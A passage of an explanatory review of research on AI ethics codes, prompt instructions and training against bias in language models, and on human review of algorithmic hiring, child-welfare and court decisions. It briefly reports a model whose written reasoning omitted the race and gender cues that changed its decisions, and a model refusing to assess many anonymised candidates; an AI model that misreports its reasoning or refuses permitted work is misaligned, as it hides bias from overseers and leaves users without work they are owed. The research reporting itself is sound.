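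Other interviews fit this account. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a study of 17 "ethics owners", employees formally responsible for ethics. Their colleagues did not always notice ethical questions, and they worked under a business logic that a company should drop an ethics initiative that cuts into profit. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), ethics teams are so new and small that contractors and volunteers do a significant part of the work.

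Deng and colleagues found that awareness has grown, the work has become more routine and companies use guidelines and toolkits more widely, but training and organisational support still lag behind. Most of the studies they reviewed relied on interviews, which are good evidence of why a code isn't put into practice but weak evidence of whether products treat anyone better.

### Do codes hold off regulation?

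Some critics think that codes do harm. They accuse companies of *ethics washing*, which means publishing principles in order to look responsible and escape binding rules. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites an essay by Wagner whose title states the charge, *Ethics as escape from regulation*. The argument needs four premises:

1. Companies write codes partly to discourage legislation.
2. A code costs a company less than a law would, because the company interprets the code itself and faces no penalty for breaking it.
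3. Legislators or voters accept the code as a substitute, so that a law arrives later or is weaker.
4. The law would have protected people better than the code does.

There is some evidence for the motive. The summary of the "ethics owners" study reports that companies and teams write their own codes "to drive off legislation". The low cost of a code is also consistent with what ethics staff describe. The argument depends most on whether codes delay laws, which is very hard to test because nobody can observe the same legislature without the codes. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) suggests how codes could delay laws. Companies hire ethicists, set up ethics boards and pay for conferences and research. Amazon, Google, Facebook, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI, a body that develops good practice and depends entirely on industry money. The collection argues that there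 is less room for real change when the debate is about "ethics" and not "politics". However, the European Union and New York City have both since adopted rules for AI in hiring. Codes did not prevent those laws, although they may have delayed or softened them. The last premise depends on how well a particular law works.

Defenders of codes can accept that companies have selfish motives and still think the codes are useful. According to earlier research cited by McNamara and colleagues, a code makes managers work out their position before a problem arises, helps with training, and gives employees a reason to refuse. A published promise can also give journalists, regulators and courts a standard to hold the company to, and legislators can borrow its wording.

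This defence is plausible, but it assumes that employees can safely invoke the code. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and the company kept the software. The charge and the defence could also both be true, since the same code could delay a law and later supply its text. A record of how often a code had stopped or changed a product would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish one.

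### Instructions to language models

Developers now give software similar instructions. A *language model* is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and users direct it with a *prompt*, an instruction in ordinary language. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) examined 40,079 files that developers use to instruct coding agents, which are language models that write software, and found statements related to ethics in 39.4 per cent of them. Most of these statements dealt with accountability, transparency, privacy or reliability, and they mainly concerned developers and maintainers rather than the people who would use the finished software.

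Such instructions are easier to test on a model than on people, because a researcher can submit the same case thousands of times and change only a name or a sentence. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The researchers had a language model draft yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or make a job offer, kept the 70 that passed their own review, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Without special instructions, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The two most effective additions to the prompt were a statement that discrimination was illegal and an instruction to decide as if the model had never seen the protected characteristics. With either, the average remaining effect would move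 a person's chance of a "yes" from 50 to about 54 per cent, and the answers still correlated closely with the original ones. Tamkin and colleagues warned that documents longer than their paragraph-long descriptions might change the result.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on several models. In simple tests, the instructions left almost no gap in interview rates by race or gender. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture taken from its careers page, or a rule to accept only the top 10 per cent. With the same instructions in place, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender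 changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a human reviewer reading it would have seen no sign of bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit inside the model. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The edit works as follows:

1. The researchers record these numbers for invented profiles of Black and white people and average them for each group.
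2. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. They find one for gender in the same way.
3. While the model reads a real résumé, they shift its numbers to the midpoint along both directions, so that they no longer lean towards either group.

The edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. However, the edit requires access to the model's internal numbers, and employers who rent a commercial model do not have that access. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions.

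Tests published in 2026 confirm that instructions are unreliable. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese résumés to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a ten-point scale, candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher than identical candidates with men's names. Telling the models to disregard name and gender, and not to infer one from the other, reduced the gap to 0.14, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested only one wording. Removing the names eliminated nearly the whole gap, as expected, because the two versions of each résumé were then identical. Real résumés contain other clues to gender, such as colleges and clubs. GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to assess 42 per cent of the anonymised candidates.

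The wording of an instruction can matter a good deal. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 models write stories and counted harmful associations between groups and traits. A request for "fairness and objectivity" made almost no difference, while an explicit ban on stereotypes reduced the associations. A specific instruction is not always enough, though, as the Japanese experiment showed. In *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested economic guidance for Indian users, a request to be fair and unbiased usually reduced bias in salary estimates but increased it in some models, including GLM 5.1. Deployers therefore have to test an instruction on their own model and task.

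### Training models to be fair

A developer can also try to make the model itself fairer through *feedback training*, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3, which was built without this training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was built with it. When the prompt named African Americans, the favourability of the adjectives the models associated with them rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the models instead read posts in African American English that didn't mention race, the adjectives they associated with the writers scored about −1 in both models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model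 to treat the dialects equally.

Those models are now obsolete, but the pattern has persisted. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. All 19 also rated the writer of a text in African American English as less hireable than the writer of the same text in standard English, by 31 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. An audit that only swapped names would have missed the dialect gap. The dialect test used 15 pairs of introductory texts, all written for the experiment, but the gap is too large and consistent to dismiss.

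Training can also widen gaps. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pairs of models before and after *alignment*, the later training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. Alignment made the advantage of female and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage of disabled candidates two and a half times as large. Across all the aligned models, women were 13 per cent more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8 per cent more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6 per cent less likely than others.

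These multiples sound worse than they are, because the models had barely responded to qualifications before alignment, and a model that chooses almost at random shows little bias. Alignment made qualifications count roughly three and a half to four and a half times as much, so relative to qualifications, disability mattered less than before, while race and gender mattered slightly more. Human employers are also a poor standard, since in earlier field experiments they gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer.

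Some newer models do better. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call back candidates who differed only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. The later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no measurable gap by race or gender. This is good evidence that developers can remove a bias they know about, at least in a short test with no company description.

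The direction of bias also depends on what a model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 per cent on average. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they kept the descriptions identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. An employer that tested its model only on choosing whom to interview could therefore miss bias in its salary estimates.

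## Experiments on human review of biased recommendations

Instructions and further training do not reliably remove bias from a model, so many governments also want a person to check its output before a decision takes effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for such checks, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green found that policymakers had hardly examined whether people can oversee an algorithm, although the policies depend on it. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people cannot do so reliably. He thinks ineffective review also does harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security about a faulty tool and lets them blame front-line staff for the tool's mistakes.

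Green would require the agency to justify an algorithm before using it, but he does not want to ban algorithms or abolish human review. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed form of review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this report.

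His proposal depends on experiments that can show whether human review is effective. Several now exist, and two large ones on hiring seem at first to contradict each other.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the first experiment. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. One was to add up numbers for five minutes, and the other was to invest borrowed money and decide how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

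Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third of them had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told them whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had really done.

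The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

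This reluctance did not protect applicants from the generic AI's bias. Professionals without an AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the generic AI, they favoured men and still discriminated against Italians. Reviewers can reject much of the biased advice they receive and still be swayed by it often enough to change which group does better.

The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The gender bias was a preference for women, so women did worse with the fair AI than with no AI. Before the task, each professional had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured. These preferences influenced their choices equally in all three conditions, so the fair AI did not reduce their influence.

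Thirteen of the professionals later volunteered for interviews. They saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on the results of their decisions. This is a small sample, but their attitude resembles what ethics staff in technology companies have described. If this attitude is common, reviewers will correct discrimination only where their employer wants them to. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own possible biases.

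### Near-copying of biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed the recommendations much more closely. Their analysis covers 528 people in the United States who screened résumés for 16 jobs, eight well paid and eight badly paid, in 1,526 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers matched these four for quality. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped to hide the study's purpose and showed who was not paying attention.

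Participants first chose candidates without an AI. They then saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Moderately biased advice copied or reversed the bias that the researchers had measured in real language models. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

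Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates has to take two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues therefore counted how often the white candidates got two places. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
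| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and followed the severe bias about 90 per cent of the time. Those who followed the severe advice still gave one of the three interviews to a candidate from the other group, so the 90 per cent is not white candidates' share of interviews. On these figures, a white candidate had about a 95 per cent chance of an interview, compared with 55 per cent for an equally qualified candidate from the other group, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without an AI, both had a chance of about 75 per cent.

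Participants who said afterwards that the AI's recommendations had not been important to them were only partly protected from its bias. Severe bias shifted their choices by only 4 per cent on average when it matched common stereotypes, such as by favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs, but by 49 per cent when it went against those stereotypes. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people guard mainly against the bias they expect.

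Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, which was to have participants take an *implicit association test* (IAT) before screening candidates. An IAT measures how strongly people connect two ideas, in this case race and social status, by timing how quickly they sort words and pictures. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first were about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

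The 13 per cent figure is weak support for the remedy. None of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The figure also averages all the scenarios, including those without an AI, so it does not show that taking the test helps people resist a biased recommendation.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The candidates are probably a large part of the explanation. Wilson and colleagues matched their candidates for quality, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse person, and an undecided participant could use its advice to break a tie. No single choice was a mistake, and the discrimination existed only in the pattern across many choices. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had said beforehand which of these they cared about,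 so they often had their own reason to disagree with the AI.

The participants also had different information. The Europeans read an explicit warning about the generic AI and could see the marks it gave for gender. The Americans saw recommendations without a warning, had less than a minute per résumé, and believed the study was about whether an AI agrees with people and saves time.

Pay may have mattered too. The Americans received a flat fee of $8.65, which gave them little reason to make the effort to disagree. The Europeans had a financial reason to follow the AI, but they may not have realised it.

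Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The results are also less contradictory than they look from the adherence figures, since in both experiments biased advice moved choices towards the group it favoured. An adherence figure alone is not evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion, because whether it is sensible to follow 90 per cent of an AI's advice depends on how often the advice is right.

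### Following advice about some people more than others

Some earlier experiments on criminal risk scores also found little automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and could revise their own. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. The researchers had told them that the program was right 68 per cent of the time, which probably made them cautious.

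In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen varied the defendant's race. Agudo and colleagues report that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Average adherence can hide this difference, and an audit of the scores alone would miss it because it arises when people use the scores. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, therefore recommends testing whether reviewers defer to a system more for some groups than for others.

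### What makes review work better

The cheapest measure is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify invented tissue samples by their predominant colour, an easy task without help. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one kind. Students misclassified 29 per cent of those ten if they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, 20 per cent if they had read that it was 80 per cent correct, and 13 per cent if they had read that it was 20 per cent wrong.

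The difference between 29 and 13 per cent was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. In a later experiment, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone. Ignorance of the error rate cannot fully explain why people followed bad advice. The uninformed students followed it even though they estimated the AI's error rate at 22 per cent, close to the true 17 per cent.

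*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the opposite worry, that measures against automation bias will make reviewers discount good advice. The students Vicente and Matute tested showed no sign of this, but they could check every answer by eye. The danger may be greater in harder tasks.

Another idea is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues gave 150 Spanish participants three criminal cases with witness statements, along with answers from a simulated AI that was wrong about the last case. In that case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who judged afterwards.

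Most of the advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent then gave the right verdict, against 34 per cent of those who had started with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging first therefore helps only if the first judgement still affects the outcome, for example if a disagreement with the AI sends the case to a second person. People who judge first also do worse when the AI is right. On the two cases that the AI had judged correctly, 35 per cent of them got both right, against 63 per cent of those who saw its answer first.

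Only 25 of the 150 participants in this experiment endorsed the AI's wrong answer, but another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. Counting only full agreement would have missed most of the harm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a similarly hidden effect, with recommendations making people more willing to say yes on weaker evidence even though their overall performance stayed the same.

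Having reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Explanations are therefore unlikely to help much in hiring and parole, where a reviewer has no quick way to check who will work well or reoffend.

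The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple task, labelling data with an AI's help. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. An employer that makes reviewers justify every override in writing, but not every acceptance, may therefore discourage the corrections it wants.

Reviewers might also do better if they could see a system's record across groups. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a tool for assessing fairness, and most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But recognising a bias in a system is easier than correcting for it in a single case.

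*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 lay people made parole decisions without an AI, with a simulated AI, and with the AI plus a chart of its supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average gap was 27 percentage points without the AI, 17 with the AI alone, and 11 with both the AI and the chart.

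Chance could explain this apparent success, because participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Accuracy was about 60 per cent in every condition. Someone who was right 60 per cent of the time for both races would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers did not matter, but their results are still too close to what chance would produce to be good evidence for the chart. The chart also did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, and participants found the system harder to use with the chart.

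### Review that only looks fair

Human review can make an algorithm's decision seem fairer even if it doesn't change the decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a person, an algorithm, or a person who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants thought the algorithm was less fair than the human judge. Giving a person the final say removed this difference, even when that person barely examined the recommendation.

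The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. A separate experiment by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, supports the main finding. People rated rulings by an AI alone as less fair, but viewed rulings by a human and an AI together much like purely human ones.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The danger is real because thorough review costs more than a quick glance. If the public cannot tell the two apart, or does not care, a court or agency that mainly wants public acceptance has little reason to pay for thorough review, and public complaints are unlikely to expose token review. These participants were judging other people's cases, though, and a defendant whose own bail depends on the review may look at it more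 closely.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while a caseworker or recruiter may use the same system for years. Longer use could make the bias worse. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly used a biased AI became more biased themselves and underestimated its influence on them. But experienced staff may learn where a system tends to fail, especially if they find out how their cases turned out.

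The simulated systems were also wrong unusually often, or biased in an unusually simple way. Agudo and colleagues' AI was wrong in one case out of three. A reviewer who sees one error in several hundred cases has less reason to stay alert. In Wilson and colleagues' severe condition, race fully determined whom the system recommended, whereas a real system may favour a group only slightly and through proxies that a reviewer does not recognise.

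Participants worked alone, with no queue of waiting cases and no manager who might object to an override. They also could not phone a referee or ask an applicant a question, which is how a real reviewer might learn something the model does not know. Real recruiters may therefore do better than the experiments suggest. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that human oversight made an AI's recommendations fairer to women and men but did not remove the bias.

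Finally, little or nothing was at stake for the people under review. The Joint Research Centre's applicants received about €6 on average, and the candidates in Wilson and colleagues' study were fictitious. Aylin Caliskan, its senior author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a randomised study that used such data. An AI voice conducted job interviews while human recruiters made the decisions, and the researchers followed candidates through to job offers, first days at work and retention.

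## Human reviewers observed at work

Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied trained staff who decide about real families, defendants and job seekers in child welfare offices, American courts and a Danish recruitment agency. The findings depend partly on whether the researchers compared reviewers' decisions with those the system would have made alone, which tests whether review corrects the system, or with those people made before the system arrived, which tests whether adding it was an improvement. Reviewers can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

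### The Allegheny County score

Most of the evidence in favour of review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires it to investigate reports of abuse, but its staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. An investigation can lead to help for the family, but also to foster care for the child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that 13.5 per cent of the county's residents are Black, yet more than half of the reports involve a Black child.

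In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how staff used the first version:

1. A call worker takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate.
2. The worker then runs the tool, which uses county records on the people involved, such as earlier reports, criminal history, mental health treatment and public assistance.
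3. One model predicts whether each child will be the subject of another report within two years if the county does not investigate. A second model predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years if it does.
4. The tool turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score for any child in the report.
5. If a child's foster care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory.
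6. A supervisor makes the final decision, and can override even a mandatory label by documenting the reason.

Neither model predicts abuse itself. The foster care model partly predicts what the county and the courts will do, and several workers told Cheng and colleagues that both target variables were poor indicators of whether a child was safe. The county dropped the prediction of further reports in 2018.

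### Overriding scores during a technical fault

For more than a year, a fault made the tool treat some records as empty, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. The county later calculated the correct scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used them to test whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

Staff did not investigate families with the same displayed score equally often, as they would have if they had relied only on the screen. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the county later provided services to more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

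Staff were worse at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families with a mandatory label and 57 per cent of those who had the label by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they noticed overestimates. This matters for discrimination because an inflated score exposes a family to a needless investigation.

Staff did not ignore the score, although a worker who did so and just read the file would also have avoided many of its errors. After the tool was introduced, staff investigated 71 per cent of families whose corrected score called for a mandatory label, up from 58 per cent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

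The fault was also unusually easy to overcome, because the correct records were still available elsewhere in the county's system. A badly chosen target variable leaves no such discrepancy for a worker to find. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

### Workers compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and no others. Between August 2016 and May 2018, this rule would have led to investigations for 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children in discretionary reports, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 62 per cent of the Black children and 53 per cent of the white children, a gap of 9 points.

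The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too high a score to families with a long record of contact with public services. The county's data includes visits to a public clinic, for example, but not to a private therapist. In one case the tool gave the maximum score to a family with a long history, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody. Some workers consciously took racial bias in the reports into account, while others said they paid no attention to race.

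Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. Another objection is that the size of the gap depends on the threshold, and 15 gave the second-largest gap of any threshold from 10 to 20. Cheng and colleagues defend 15 as the point where the tool's "high risk" label begins, and the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold they tried.

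The original data also contained errors. *Extended Analysis*, by Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), used a corrected dataset from the county and found gaps of 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 points for staff who used it. The main result therefore held, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The score alone had been more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0 against 46.5 per cent) but was less accurate in the second (48.4 against 50.4 per cent).

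The corrected data also change the conclusion about human review. Before the tool arrived, staff had investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The later gap of 7.1 points is almost the same. The simplest explanation is that staff went on deciding much as before and so kept most of the score's disparity out of their decisions. This is a benefit of review compared with full automation, but it is not evidence that review made the office fairer than it was before the tool.

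### Workers compared with the past

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019 and found an improvement. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or roughly half, although that estimate is less certain.

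Most of the reduction in investigations came from families with scores of 18 to 20, among whom the racial gap fell by 6 points, or 65 per cent. The tool usually assigns these families to an investigation unless a supervisor objects. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among the highest-scoring families lasted. Restricting staff's discretion therefore seems to have reduced the racial gap more than giving them information did.

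This result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues. The tool could have made staff more consistent about the most serious cases, while staff corrected some of its excesses elsewhere. But part of the gap may have closed because staff investigated more white families. Among reports that staff chose not to investigate, foster care placements within six months became 22 per cent less common for white families and 11 per cent less common for Black families. The added investigations were a gain if they protected children, but closer to levelling down if they only burdened more white families. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

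A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes that happened at the same time. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills in another child welfare agency, avoids this problem by giving workers access to a risk score at random. Access reduced the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children, and Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it also reduced hospital admissions for injuries. This is good evidence that a score can improve human decisions even without a default. The evidence on racial disparity is weaker, since only 4 per cent of the children involved with the agency were Black.

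### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Most of the evidence against relying on human discretion comes from the courts. Kentucky has used risk scores for defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In 2011, it became one of the first states to require judges to use them (The Intercept, 2020). From June of that year, judges also received a recommendation not to demand money bail from lower-risk defendants.

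Judges often disregarded the risk assessment's recommendations. The American Constitution Society (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but the actual increase was four points, from 63 to 67 per cent.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges received the new recommendation only for defendants below a cut-off, and only after June 2011, so Albright could compare how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off. For cases near it, the recommendation made judges 40 per cent more likely to set no money bail. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice are blamed less if a released defendant commits a crime.

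Albright found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A recommendation that treated the two groups alike therefore widened the gap between them. Any relevant facts that judges knew and the score left out do not easily explain why the gap grew, because judges had known such facts before June 2011 too.

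Differences between judges also contributed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in an earlier version of Albright's study, judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more closely. The statewide gap could therefore have grown even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants the same.

Virginia judges receive a risk score when they sentence people for certain felonies. In early results, Doleac (2019) found that a score just above the "low-risk" cut-off raised the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. Offenders just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise very similar, so the label probably caused the difference. But the final study, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Judges departed systematically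 from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other aims.

The findings from Virginia are weaker evidence against human review than those from Kentucky, because preventing reoffending is only one purpose of a sentence and a judge may have a good reason to give it less weight. They do show that testing a score's accuracy cannot establish what will happen when judges use it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) similarly complain that research on algorithmic bias has neglected whether recommendations help people make better decisions. They developed a method for testing this experimentally and applied it to a risk score for defendants awaiting trial.

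### Recruiters at Jobindex

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can look through this list before searching the database or go straight to the search. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters.

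The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. It divides the share of women in the database who reach a given stage by the share of men who do, a measure similar to the impact ratio.

| Stage | Recruiters who skipped the list | AI alone | Recruiters who examined the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's 100 recommendations | – | 0.642 | – |
| Candidates viewed | 0.687 | – | 0.734 |
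| CVs opened | 0.693 | – | 0.783 |
| Candidates contacted | 0.813 | 0.699 | 0.854 |

The AI did not contact anyone, so 0.699 is what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list. Recruiters who examined the list did better, both when choosing from it (0.791) and when searching for more candidates afterwards (0.876).

The improvement on the AI's own list is convincing because it holds within the same set of vacancies. The advantage of combining recruiters with the AI is less convincing. The study's text puts the difference between the two groups of recruiters at 0.063, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also chose when to examine the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. For the vacancies where they examined it, the top of the AI's list already had a ratio of 0.710. This implies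 a ratio of roughly 0.68 for the vacancies where they skipped it, so much of the apparent advantage may come from differences between the vacancies.

The ratios also do not measure discrimination directly, because they compare contacted candidates with everyone whose CV was online, not with those qualified for the job. An agency with many vacancies for electricians would contact more men even if it treated every applicant fairly. When Kaya and Bogers looked at individual fields, they found that men were over-represented among contacted candidates in five of the ten fields with the largest share of women, while women were over-represented in only one of the ten fields with the largest share of men.

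### Missing outcomes

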